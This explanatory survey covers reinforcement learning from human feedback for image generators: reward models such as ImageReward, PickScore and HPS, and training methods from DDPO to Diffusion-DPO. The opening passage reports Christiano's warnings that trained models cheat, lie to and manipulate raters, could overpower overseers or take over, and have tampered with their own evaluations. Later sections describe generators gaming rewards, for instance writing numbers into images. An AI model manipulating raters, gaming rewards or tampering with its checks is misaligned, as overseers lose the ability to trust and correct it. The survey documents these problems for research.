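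He had expected simple versions to run into trouble from the start, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. In the 2023 discussion, he had also agreed with critics that models trained with RLHF would probably try to get high ratings, including by manipulating their raters. He thought some would behave well only until they could overpower their overseers.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public lectures he gave in Toronto, by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In his introduction to the version published by Christiano and Wiblin, the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarises the argument that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. TheZvi's summary of a podcast interview,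 *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), adds the claim that models will by default carry this aim from training into the real world. Christiano's evidence includes recent tests in which AI agents tampered with their own evaluation and broke into outside computer systems, according to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026).

The warning also applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Automatic checks remove the labellers' mistakes, but a model can learn to pursue a high score from a program just as it can learn to pursue a labeller's approval.

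Christiano's forecasts have changed more than his view of the method. Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, lists his estimates for the arrival of very advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, in remarks quoted by TheZvi, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down, and said his most obvious past mistake was underestimating the speed of progress. He now favours slowing down. His 2023 defence relied on having time to study failures in weaker systems and fix them before they became dangerous, and a much shorter timetable leaves less time for that.

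## Teaching reward models to judge images

In early 2023, researchers began to apply RLHF to images. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, cited the method's success with language models as their motive. They worked on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available diffusion model that made attractive pictures but often got the details of a prompt wrong, especially the number of objects.

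### Labels for count, colour and background

Lee and colleagues built about 2,700 prompts by combining animals and everyday objects with numbers from one to six, nine colours and eight backgrounds, as in "Two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion made 27,528 images from them. Two labellers saw three images at a time and marked each one good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. In the resulting dataset, 70% of the images for colour prompts are marked good, but only 34% of those for count prompts. The team didn't ask for comparisons because the criteria were clear enough, but they expected rankings to be more useful for artistic prompts.

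The reward model builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, called the CLIP score, is a common measure of how well an image fits a text.

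Lee and colleagues fed both embeddings into a small network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. They trained it to reduce the squared difference between this score and the labeller's rating, which was 1 for good and 0 for bad. A score of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 if the labeller marked the image good and 0.64 if the labeller marked it bad. A score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance that a labeller would approve, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has meaning only relative to another score.

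The reward model also had a second task. For each image marked good, a program wrote several wrong prompts, such as "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and the reward model had to pick out the true one. Its probability for prompt i is

P(i) = exp(r_i / T) / sum over all prompts j of exp(r_j / T)

where r_i is the image's score with prompt i and T is a constant, set to 2. Apart from T, this is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for a choice among four answers, but here the prompts compete and the image stays the same. The extra task required no more labelling and made the reward model more accurate. It predicted people's preferences better than the CLIP score, with about 80% accuracy on objects that were not in its training data.

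### Reward-weighted training

To train the generator, Lee and colleagues minimised

average of [−r(x, z) log p(x|z)] + β × average of [−log p(x|z)]

where x is an image, z is its prompt and p is the probability that the generator gives to the image. The first average covers images that the original generator had already made. It amounts to supervised fine-tuning in which each image counts in proportion to its score, so an image with a score of 0.9 pulls nine times as hard as one with 0.1. The second average covers 625,000 images from the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues took this term from InstructGPT to prevent overfitting to a small and repetitive set of images.

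This isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because the generator never learns from images it makes during training. Lee and colleagues thought fresh samples and a KL penalty might make reinforcement learning work better than this method, but they left it for future work because it needs a lot of tuning.

The method weights each image by its score, and no score is below zero, so training on even a bad image makes the generator more likely to produce similar ones. PPO, by contrast, makes worse-than-expected outputs less likely. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried the method on prompts from real users, and people preferred its images to the original generator's only 40% of the time. The researchers blamed the positive weights for this result.

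The results were much better on Lee's own simple prompts. Nine labellers compared images from the fine-tuned and original models for each of 120 prompts. In 50% of cases, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Image quality declined slightly, with at least seven labellers preferring the original model in 15% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 10%. Some images had oversaturated colours or repeated objects, and images for the same prompt were sometimes less varied. Lee and colleagues suspected that similar oversaturated images had received good labels. Labellers who only have to check that a dog is green have little reason to reject an image because the colour looks unnatural.

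The pretraining images limited the loss of image quality, which the team measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are more alike. It rose from 14.0 to 26.6 when the generator trained only on labelled images, to 21.0 when the team added unlabelled generated images, and to 16.8 when they added the pretraining images as well. The last two versions had the same average reward.

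The team also left the generator unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best 4 of 16 images. This improved the match almost as much, with at least seven votes in 46% of cases, and did not reduce quality. The training therefore probably caused much of the loss in quality, although picking 4 of 16 images exploits a reward model's mistakes far less than 10,000 training updates do.

### Users and paid labellers

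*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argued that human feedback could capture both an image's beauty and how closely it matched the prompt. Wu and colleagues downloaded the history of a Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, usually received four images, and sent one back for refinement. The researchers treated 25,205 of these selections, by 2,659 users, as preferences and fine-tuned CLIP to predict them. The resulting Human Preference Score (HPS) picked the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 33% for CLIP, 42% for people and 26% for random guessing. But nobody had asked the users which image was best, and some may have sent back a flawed one because it was worth fixing.

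Xu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, instead hired labellers and gave them written criteria. The team chose 10,000 varied prompts from a public collection of 1.8 million, with four to nine images for each. Labellers rated every image from 1 to 7 on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. They also marked faults such as malformed bodies, which they found in about 21% of images, and then ranked the images for each prompt. After two months the team had 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.

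Fidelity meant that an image should look realistic and attractive and have no obvious errors, such as a unicorn with two horns. When criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually outranked the match with the prompt. These rules closely resemble OpenAI's, which ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Xu and colleagues may have adapted them by replacing truthfulness with fidelity, since one of their rules still mentions "truthfulness" where the others have fidelity.

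ImageReward uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as InstructGPT's reward model. It starts from BLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. It overfitted quickly until the researchers froze 70% of its layers. It matched the labellers' choices in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, compared with 54.8% for the CLIP score. The paper's claim of a 38.6% advantage over CLIP seems to come from a different test, in which people preferred ImageReward's selections to CLIP's by 69.3% to 30.7%.

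The model's accuracy of 65.1% is close to the rate at which two labellers agreed with each other, 65.3%. That rate is 31% of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement, compared with 46% for InstructGPT's labellers, who agreed 73% of the time. People apparently disagree more about pictures than about answers to instructions, even after studying the same guidelines.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) objected in *Pick-a-Pic* that paid labellers don't know what a prompt's writer had in mind, so they built a web app in which people judged images for their own prompts. A user sees two images and picks one or declares a tie, and then the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. In a pilot, this design produced better agreement and kept people more engaged than showing four images or forbidding ties. The training data contain 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users.

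Kirstain and colleagues' reward model, PickScore, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on users' choices between pairs of images generated from their own prompts. A tie counts as half a vote for each image, as in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work. PickScore scored 70.5% on held-out comparisons, against 60.8% for the original CLIP and 68.0% for human experts. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the experts were friends and colleagues who saw only the prompt and the images. The test also had just 500 comparisons, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The experts' difficulty still suggests how hard it is to guess what a stranger wanted, which InstructGPT's labellers also had to do.

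ImageReward scored only 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic's test, and PickScore only 61.6% on ImageReward's, so neither had learned a general standard of what makes a good picture. Pick-a-Pic's users also differ in their preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal rewards to the recorded choices of 631 of the most active users.

### Matching the prompt and looking good

Image labellers mainly had to judge whether an image matched its prompt and whether it looked good. The first judgment is much like checking whether a robot has completed its task, since anyone can see how many dogs are in a picture or which drawer a robot has opened. The second is closer to a matter of taste, and it matters a lot because a short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified.

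InstructGPT's labellers also had to balance several criteria, but a text answer that ignores the instruction is rarely useful, however well written. With images, a user who asked for three dogs may still keep a beautiful picture of two. A single comparison doesn't show whether an image was chosen for its looks or for its match to the prompt. If the winners are usually prettier, a reward model can predict most choices while making little use of the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored a more attractive image above a more faithful one.

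### Newer generators, older judgements

Reward models for images also become outdated. In 2023, a reward model could often pick the better image by detecting a malformed hand. As generators improve, such obvious faults become rarer, and the reward model has to judge differences that its training data hardly covered.

Later versions of HPS used larger and broader datasets. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) collected 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images from a wide range of sources. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model and trained it on more than a million pairs, including images from newer generators.

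*HPSv3++* (2026) attributes the ageing of reward models to the arrival of better generators and to reinforcement learning itself, which moves a generator's images away from those that labellers judged. To collect new data, its researchers generated six images for each of 185,000 prompts with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator absent from HPSv3's training data. Labellers compared pairs of these images twice, once on how well they followed the prompt and once on aesthetic quality. Both images in a pair came from the same generator, as they do when a generator is trained on the reward. In older datasets, a reward model could often pick the preferred image simply by recognising the stronger generator.

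The team then discarded any label that both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with, which reduced the comparisons from about 309,000 to 212,000. This removed mistakes, but probably also cases where people were right and both models were wrong, which are the most useful for updating an old reward model. The test comparisons went through the same filter, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. On these tests, HPSv3 scored about 75% for aesthetics and 73% for following the text, while HPSv3++ scored 79% and 88%.

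To keep what HPSv3 had already learned, the researchers checked each training update against the old data and removed any part that would have made the model worse on that data. They also gave HPSv3++ information about how far the generator's training had progressed. During that training, images for the same prompt become more alike, and in one example the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. HPSv3++ learns to spread its scores more widely at later stages of the generator's training.

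A wider spread doesn't by itself make the scores more accurate. Doubling every score doubles the spread without changing which image wins, and GRPO divides by the spread anyway. Better evidence comes from a test in which twelve labellers compared Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3 on 100 prompts. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. However, HPSv3++ did slightly worse than HPSv3 on the older tests from ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic.

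Another remedy is to keep collecting judgements. Arena, a company that runs a public ranking of AI models, asks users to vote between two images without knowing which generators made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. But when the team trained a generator on this reward alone, the score kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore. Ban and colleagues say this is partly because details such as one missing object seldom decide a vote.

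### Reward models that can't count

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used image rewards all fail to penalise structural faults in pictures. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can tell what a picture contains by pairing each image with a correct and an incorrect caption and checking which caption the model scored higher. Because the image is the same for both captions, its beauty can't affect the result. The table shows each model's percentage of correct choices, where 50% is chance, alongside its accuracy on ImageReward's human comparisons.

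| Model | Human comparisons | Arrangement of objects (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
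| Qwen3-2B, no preference training | 55.3 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-2B, human comparisons only | 66.3 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-2B, human comparisons and caption pairs | 66.3 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens a model's ability to understand pictures. They compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they treat as its starting point. But the HPSv3++ paper says HPSv3 started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap in scores may come from the different Qwen versions. Su and colleagues' own experiment with Qwen3-2B gives clearer evidence. After training on ImageReward's comparisons, the model's average score across all the visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%.

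The explanation is easier to see if the score is split into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + b(x, c)

Here a(x) is the average score of image x over all prompts, and b(x, c) is what prompt c adds or subtracts. In an ordinary comparison the images differ, so a reward model can often fit the labeller's choice by adjusting a alone. If the image stays the same and the prompts differ, a(x) cancels out, so the model can fit the choice only by adjusting b.

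Su and colleagues therefore added about 37,000 pairs of correct and incorrect captions, made from existing datasets without new labelling. The average on the visual tests recovered to 85.3%, and accuracy on human comparisons stayed at 66.3%. Lee and colleagues had used the same idea in their 2023 prompt-picking task.

Ban and colleagues keep the preference score and add a checklist. A language model turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain, and a vision-language model answers them for each new image. The share of yes answers becomes a second reward. Another set of questions penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts with strict requirements, since adding flowers to a picture of a country road may be reasonable. With these rewards, the generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points in Arena's ranking, which corresponds to winning about 60%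 of votes against its original version. Arena's users supplied both the training votes and the votes used to evaluate the result, so other people might not see as much improvement.

A judge could also reason in writing before giving a score. Su and colleagues tested one such model, UnifiedReward-Think, which predicted only 53.6% of ImageReward's human comparisons. The related UnifiedReward, which doesn't have this long reasoning, predicted 60.0%. This is weak evidence against written reasoning, because UnifiedReward-Think was built to compare two images but was tested on rating them one at a time.

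Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, found a way to use reasoning without generating it each time the model scores an image. Their labellers at Alibaba rated images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on four criteria: match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Ziegler and colleagues had given up on ratings because people used the scale differently. Alibaba gave its labellers 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each criterion.

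Jin and colleagues also dropped the Bradley-Terry penalty, which keeps shrinking as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows. If labellers rate two images 4 and 3.5, the penalty is 0.47 when the model's scores differ by the correct 0.5, but falls to 0.05 when they differ by 3. The new penalty is smallest when the gap between the model's scores matches the gap between the labellers' ratings.

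A 27-billion-parameter model learned to write out its reasoning before scoring an image, and it agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time on Alibaba's internal test. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the larger model's scores without writing out reasoning, and it reached 88.6%.

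## Training image generators on human preferences

A reward model can pick the best of many images, but generating them all takes extra compute. Researchers therefore wanted to train the generator itself, as OpenAI had trained its language models. PPO requires calculating how much more or less likely an output has become since the policy produced it. This is easy for text, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But a diffusion model can reach the same picture through a vast number of different sequences of noisy images, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them, which no program can calculate exactly.

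Since 2023, researchers have avoided this problem by working with the individual denoising steps, by sending the reward model's gradient back through the generator, or by training on comparisons without a reward model.

### Each denoising step as an action

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead of the probability of the finished image. Its method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats generating an image as a short game in which each denoising step is an action. The policy draws the next image from a bell curve with a fixed spread and a centre set by the network. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the finished image.

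The height of a bell curve at any point is simple to calculate, so each step has an exact probability. The algorithm then changes the network in the direction

average of [r(x₀, c) × sum over all steps of ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

where c is the prompt, x_t is the noisy image at step t, x₀ is the finished image, r is its score, and ∇ log p is the change to the network that would make a step more likely. Suppose the network puts the centre for one pixel at 0.50 and the random draw comes out at 0.56. If the finished image scores well, the algorithm moves the centre towards 0.56, and if it scores badly, away from it. "Well" means better than usual for that prompt, because DDPO keeps a running average of the scores for each prompt and subtracts it.

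All 50 steps of an image share one score, so a single image gives very little information about which steps were good. The algorithm relies on many images to work this out. In each round, it generates 256 images, scores them and updates the network. The more successful of its two versions makes four updates per round and uses PPO's limit on how far each batch can move the policy.

Lee and colleagues' reward weighting, by comparison, treats the whole image as a single action. In place of the finished image's probability, it uses the ordinary denoising loss, which is related to that probability only through a bound. Black and colleagues therefore considered the method a very rough way to raise the reward. To improve on the version Lee's team used, they repeated it over several rounds with new images, and they also tried training only on the best tenth of the images. DDPO still earned more reward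 for the same number of scored images on every task they compared. More frequent rounds helped reward weighting up to a point and then hurt it, and it never matched DDPO.

### Drawings, tiny files and eight turtles

Three of DDPO's tasks started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and simple prompts naming an animal. Two of them based the reward on the image's file size after JPEG compression, with one favoring smaller files and the other larger ones. Web captions rarely mention file size, so prompts can't reliably control it. The policy learned to shrink files by removing the background and smoothing the animal, and to enlarge them by adding sharp edges and fine noise.

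Only the third task used human judgements. Its reward came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a simple model on top of CLIP that other researchers had fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Most of the highest-rated images in that data are artworks, and the policy shifted from natural-looking pictures of animals to artistic drawings. The labellers had rated pictures of all kinds, and probably none of them intended their ratings to turn realistic pictures into artistic ones.

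For a fourth task, Black and colleagues replaced labellers with the vision-language model LLaVA. LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The prompts described 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator always failed on some of them, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing, since every attempt would have failed. Instead, it learned from prompts that sometimes worked, and the skill carried over to the dolphin, as well as to new animals, everyday objects and a new activity, taking an exam. Nearly all the images became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for this. The researchers suspected that animals doing chores appear mostly as cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily.

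DDPO had no KL penalty, and long training ruined the images. The policy that maximised file size eventually produced pure noise. When the prompts asked for a number of animals, the policy learned to write the number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and because of the text, LLaVA's count was six. The researchers inspected the images themselves and chose the last version of each policy before it began to deteriorate. This works in a research project, but it relies on the human judgement that the reward model was supposed to replace.

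### A penalty on every step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed nearly the same method independently and added a KL penalty. They would have liked to measure how far the distribution of finished images had moved from the original generator's, but this needs the same unknown probabilities. They proved that the divergence for finished images is never greater than the sum of the divergences for the steps:

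KL(finished images) ≤ sum over all steps of average KL(step)

Both the new and the original generator use bell curves with the same spread, so the divergence for a step is the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the squared spread. DPOK penalises the sum of these divergences over all steps. In text, a penalty on every token applies directly to the answer, because the tokens are the output. A diffusion model's intermediate images are not shown to the user, but DPOK would still penalise a policy that reached the same final pictures through different intermediate ones.

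Fan and colleagues used DPOK, with ImageReward as the reward model, to train a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". They compared DPOK with reward weighting on 20,000 images from the original generator, the same number that DPOK generated during training, and used a KL penalty in both methods. Labellers, eight per question, preferred DPOK's images for both their match with the prompt and their quality. The images from reward weighting were often oversaturated, as Lee and colleagues had also found. Reward weighting can only train the generator to imitate the better images it already makes, while DPOK scores new images throughout training. Without the KL penalty, DPOK's images also developed unnatural colours and shapes.

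Human judgements can correct how an image generator responds to an ambiguous prompt. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey when given the prompt "Four roses", because a brand of bourbon has that name. After training, it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score for this prompt rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 varied prompts at once also raised the average score, from 0.13 to 0.58, without lowering scores on the LAION aesthetics predictor, but it took longer and needed more tuning.

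Black and colleagues later used DDPO to train one model on the same four prompts, without a KL penalty, and got higher scores than those published for DPOK. On the wolves prompt, though, the aesthetics score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. The comparison stopped only slightly earlier, at 20,000, so the penalty might have looked more useful in a longer run.

### Adding noise to flow models

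The leading image generators soon moved to rectified flow, whose deterministic steps have no useful probabilities. They also leave the policy nothing to explore with except the choice of starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by putting randomness into the steps during training. Their update rule can be written as

x_next = x_det − (σ²Δ / 2t) × n + σ√Δ × ε

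Here x_det is the image the ordinary, deterministic step would give, n is the network's current estimate of the starting noise, and ε is fresh noise. The time t runs from 1 for pure noise down to 0 for a finished picture, Δ is the length of the step, and σ sets the amount of randomness. Adding noise alone would leave the image noisier than the images the network was trained on at that stage, so the middle term removes a little more of the old noise. In the limit of small steps, the original generator produces the same range of images as before at every stage, although each image takes a random path.

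Each step again draws from a bell curve, so the method can continue much as in DDPO. *DanceGRPO*, another method from 2025, makes the same conversion. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives one update rule for both.

These methods judge each image by GRPO's group score, the number of standard deviations the image's reward lies above or below the average for images from the same prompt. For example, if four images have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely.

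Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same four scores. The division is convenient because it makes prompts with large and small rewards count equally. But if four images are about equally good and the reward model's errors are around 0.01, those errors change the policy as much as a real difference would.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, two of which used a program to calculate the reward. One program detected objects and checked their number, colour and position. For example, an image of three giraffes received a reward of 0.75 when the prompt specified four. The other program read the text on a sign and counted the wrong letters. Only the third task used a reward learned from people, PickScore. The table shows each result with and without a KL penalty. The researchers calculated ImageReward and DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality,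 on a separate set of prompts.

| Model | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 63% objects, 59% text, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
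| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The KL penalty barely reduced task performance and preserved image quality, though training took longer. Black and colleagues had relied on early stopping, partly because Gao and colleagues' text results suggested that a KL penalty does no better. Liu and colleagues found that the two were not equivalent here. The giraffe-counting reward doesn't measure whether the animals look like giraffes, so the penalty had to preserve the other qualities that made the pictures good. It served a similar purpose in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks.

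With PickScore as the reward, the quality measures looked fine even without the penalty. But the images had converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Neither measure in the table can detect this, since both score one image at a time. The researchers also thought their quality measures overlapped too much with PickScore to be a good check on it.

The 95% on objects comes from the same detection program that supplied the reward, so it could partly reflect that program's biases. On a different benchmark, the gains were smaller but clear for most skills. Scores rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for placing objects correctly and from 0.59 to 0.68 for numbers, but fell slightly for texture. Accuracy also rose from 13% to 48% on prompts with five or six objects, although the policy had trained on prompts with two to four.

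Liu and colleagues used only 10 denoising steps for the images in training, compared with 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times as fast. The training images were worse, but the algorithm relies only on how they compare with one another. The amount of noise also had to be right. Too little slowed the policy's exploration, and too much made the images so bad that every reward was zero.

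People normally use the finished generator without the added noise. Before training, the noisy and deterministic samplers produce the same range of images, but nothing guarantees this afterwards. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. Training a generator with DDPO on ImageReward raised its score from 0.32 to 0.92 with the noisy sampler and to 0.84 with the deterministic one, so about an eighth of the gain was lost in normal use. Training with 20% more noise than standard raised the scores to 1.03 and 0.92, but with 50% more they fell back. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion and trains with the deterministic sampler.

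### Following the reward model's gradient

DDPO and Flow-GRPO use only one number from each image, its score, which can come from any source, such as a person, the file size or a program that counts giraffes. A reward model can provide more than a score because it is a neural network. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can calculate how the score would change if any pixel changed slightly. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each has 786,432 numbers, and one calculation shows how best to adjust them all to raise the score. Backpropagation can then continue from the pixels back into the generator to find how to change its weights.

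Xu and colleagues' ReFL (reward feedback learning), published together with ImageReward, trains the generator using the gradient of the reward score. The finished picture can be estimated at any point in the denoising. When the researchers scored these estimates over 40 steps, all of them scored badly up to step 15, and the scores reliably separated good images from bad ones only from about step 30. ReFL therefore runs the generator normally to a randomly chosen step among the last ten, takes one more step, estimates the finished picture, and sends the gradient of its score back through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable. To limit overfitting, the researchers gave the reward a small weight and also kept training on pretraining images, much as Ouyang and colleagues had done with text.

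Labellers preferred ReFL's images to the original generator's 59% of the time on prompts from real users, compared with 40% for reward weighting. The researchers also tried RAFT, which repeatedly generates images, keeps those with the highest scores and trains on them. Its win rate fell from 50% after one round to 31% after two and 21% after three. All these methods used the same reward model, ImageReward, so whether the images got better or much worse depended on how the generator learned from it.

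Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, sent the gradient through many steps instead of one. A single late step can improve only the fine detail, because the early steps determine what the picture contains. But using many steps takes a lot of memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. For Stable Diffusion with 50 steps, these take up about 1 terabyte. The team first froze the generator and trained small matrices added to its layers, with 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, which halved the memory. They then stored only some of the intermediate results and recalculated the others when needed. This reduced the total to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor, but roughly doubled the computation per update.

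The method, AlignProp, reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes with version 2 of the Human Preference Score as the reward, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four processors. In tests with 500 responses each, people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% for their match with the text. Against ReFL, the figures were 71% and 65%.

It also failed fast when the gradient ran through all 50 steps on every update. The generator collapsed within two passes through the training data and made the same image whatever the prompt. The team fixed this by choosing the number of steps at random for each update, from 0 to 50. They still listed over-optimisation as the method's main limitation.

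Gradients make a reward model easy to exploit because they point to whatever changes raise the score fastest, whether or not a person would notice or like them. If a reward model gives higher scores to images with a faint pattern of saturated pixels, DDPO has to produce some of that pattern by chance before it can learn to make more, while AlignProp can follow the gradient directly toward it. The turtles show that random search also finds loopholes, but gradients find them faster. That leaves less time to notice the problem, which matters if the remedy is to look at the images and stop training.

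The gradient also requires a reward that changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike a count of giraffes or a person's vote. To train for small files, Prabhudesai and colleagues first had to train a version of CLIP to predict file size, then used its prediction as the reward. This reward includes the model's errors, whereas DDPO could use the exact file size.

### Direct preference optimization

All these methods need a reward model. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that language models can do without one. Their method, DPO, starts from the best possible policy for a reward with a KL penalty, which is π* = ρ exp(r/β) / Z, where ρ is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Normally the reward is known and the policy is what training has to find. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this round:

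r(x) = β log(π*(x) / ρ(x)) + β log Z

So every policy is the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal which one. Z is still a problem, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both outputs if they answer the same prompt. It cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A) / ρ(A)) − β log(π*(B) / ρ(B))

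DPO puts the right-hand side, calculated for the policy being trained, into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), gives the resulting penalty for each comparison, which is the same as the one used to train a reward model but with β log(π/ρ) in place of the score.

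In the earlier example with two answers, the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards were 0 and 2, and with β = 1 the best policy gave them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The difference in reward can be calculated from the probabilities alone as ln(0.45/0.1) − ln(0.55/0.9), which is about 2 and matches the actual difference. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers would choose the second answer 88% of the time for a difference of 2, and a policy that learned from such comparisons would reach the same probabilities as the best policy.

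DPO is much simpler than PPO because it needs no reward model, value function or new outputs during training. But the policy learns only from the pairs in the dataset. If it drifts towards outputs unlike those in the dataset, no labeller or reward model scores the new ones, so nothing corrects the drift.

### From text to diffusion

The formula again contains the probability of a whole output, which a diffusion model can't compute. Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted the formula in a method called Diffusion-DPO. They make three replacements in the derivation.

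They use the probability of the whole path from noise to image, which is a product of bell curves, instead of the probability of the finished image. The dataset contains finished images but not the paths that led to them, so they make up a path by adding noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. Calculating every step would be slow, so they pick one step at random for each update. The average penalty over random steps is never smaller than the penalty for the whole path, so reducing the average also limits the penalty for the whole path.

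After these replacements, the comparison of probabilities becomes a comparison of errors. Let e be the policy's squared error in estimating the noise in an image, minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The chance of the labeller's choice is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (e_chosen − e_rejected)))

where k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Training makes the policy better than the reference model at removing noise from the image people chose, or worse at removing it from the one they rejected. An update needs only ordinary denoising calculations, with no image generated from start to finish.

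The "or" in that sentence is a problem. If the policy's error falls by 0.2 on the chosen image and stays the same on the rejected one, the difference is −0.2. If its error rises by 0.1 on the chosen image and by 0.3 on the rejected one, the difference is also −0.2, although the policy has become worse at both. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that as training with Diffusion-DPO went on, the error on the chosen images kept growing and the generator drifted towards oversaturated or distorted pictures.

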